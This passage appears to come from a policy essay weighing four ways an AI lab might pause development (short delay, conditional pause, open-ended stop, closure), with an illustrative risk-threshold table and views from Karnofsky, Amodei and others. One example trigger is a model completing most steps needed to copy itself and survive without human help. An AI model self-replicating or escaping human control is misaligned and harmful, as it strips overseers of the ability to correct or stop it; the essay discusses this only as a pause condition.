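The table compares four designs. Its thresholds are illustrative. They assume that any rules would remove 5 points of risk and that a failed pause would add 0.02, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 point under the four designs, respectively.

| Design | Cost to the lab | Credibility | Reversibility | Threshold for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay | Some weeks of progress | Low | Easy to end | 0.4% |
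| Conditional pause with published restart terms | Depends on how long it takes to meet the terms | Moderate, or high if outsiders judge the terms | Ends when the lab meets the terms | 4% |
| Open-ended stop | Probably its place at the frontier | High for sincerity | Easy to announce, hard to recover from | 9% |
| Closure | The whole business | Highest for sincerity | Practically none | 17% |

A design with a low threshold may also have almost no chance of producing rules, so it isn't necessarily the best choice. A short delay that loses a lab less than it gains from good publicity doesn't distinguish sincere labs from insincere ones. A pause that requires a larger sacrifice has a higher threshold but may also be more likely to pass it.

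#### A short delay

A short delay can be worthwhile even if it persuades nobody. If the safety work done during a pause removes D points of risk, the threshold falls to (L − D)/(G + L), and when D is larger than L, the pause is justified without any signal. Mathur reports that during its November delay, Anthropic has been setting up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and replacing outside software with its own. If these measures reduce risk by more than the loss of six weeks increases it, the delay was a good decision whatever Congress does.

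#### A conditional pause

A conditional pause is an if-then commitment that also sets terms for restarting. For example, a lab could promise to stop when a model completes 80 per cent of the steps needed to copy itself and survive without human help. More people may support this than an immediate halt, because it is easy to agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system. But a conditional pause is harder to explain briefly, and a company could design its models to stay just below the limit.

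If the company judges its own models, a conditional promise to pause can also distort its assessment of the danger. Karnofsky writes that under Anthropic's old policy, the company faced enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked the capabilities that would have required a pause. He felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. An outside evaluator who decided whether a model had those capabilities would have less reason to overlook them.

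Observers can't hold a company to a condition for pausing that they haven't seen or can't test. Karnofsky says he has a private document on the circumstances that would justify a unilateral pause, but he hasn't turned it into a commitment because much would depend on the political climate and on who would find the evidence convincing. Amodei has promised to stop if he ever comes to believe that safe AI is impossible, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Anthropic would discover this and then stop.

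Even a published condition has limited value if the company can change it, as Anthropic did. Karnofsky answers that changing the policy was far from easy, because his revision took about a year of effort. But outsiders could not see most of that work.

The restart terms should also cover the case where a lab never solves the problem that made it stop, while rivals build stronger models anyway. METR's early guidance on responsible scaling policies, which Karnofsky's post quotes, allowed a developer to continue in such a case if it told its employees, board and government that its scaling was no longer safe. A restart on these terms would give observers less reason to conclude that the danger had passed.

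#### An open-ended stop

A pause with high standards for restarting could become open-ended. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky imagined a global pause that would end only when developers clearly knew how to continue with negligible risk of catastrophe. Another pause might follow soon afterwards, and he thought this cycle could plausibly last for decades. A single company could hardly survive that long without new models.

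An open-ended stop would also be hard to reverse fully, because the company could resume training at any time but couldn't make former staff, customers or investors return. In the fictional report of Anthropic's pause, an analyst says that resuming a week later would not undo the damage. If so, the company would gain little by resuming, which makes the stop more credible but also makes a mistaken stop more harmful.

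#### Closure

A lab that closes can't respond to what happens next, whether by offering rivals a mutual halt or by running new tests when officials ask for better evidence. Supporters of closing can reply that governments would ignore anything less drastic, and that each step in a gradual series would be less shocking. But a lab that has only stopped development can still close later, after seeing how governments respond, whereas a closed lab has no practical way to reopen at the frontier.
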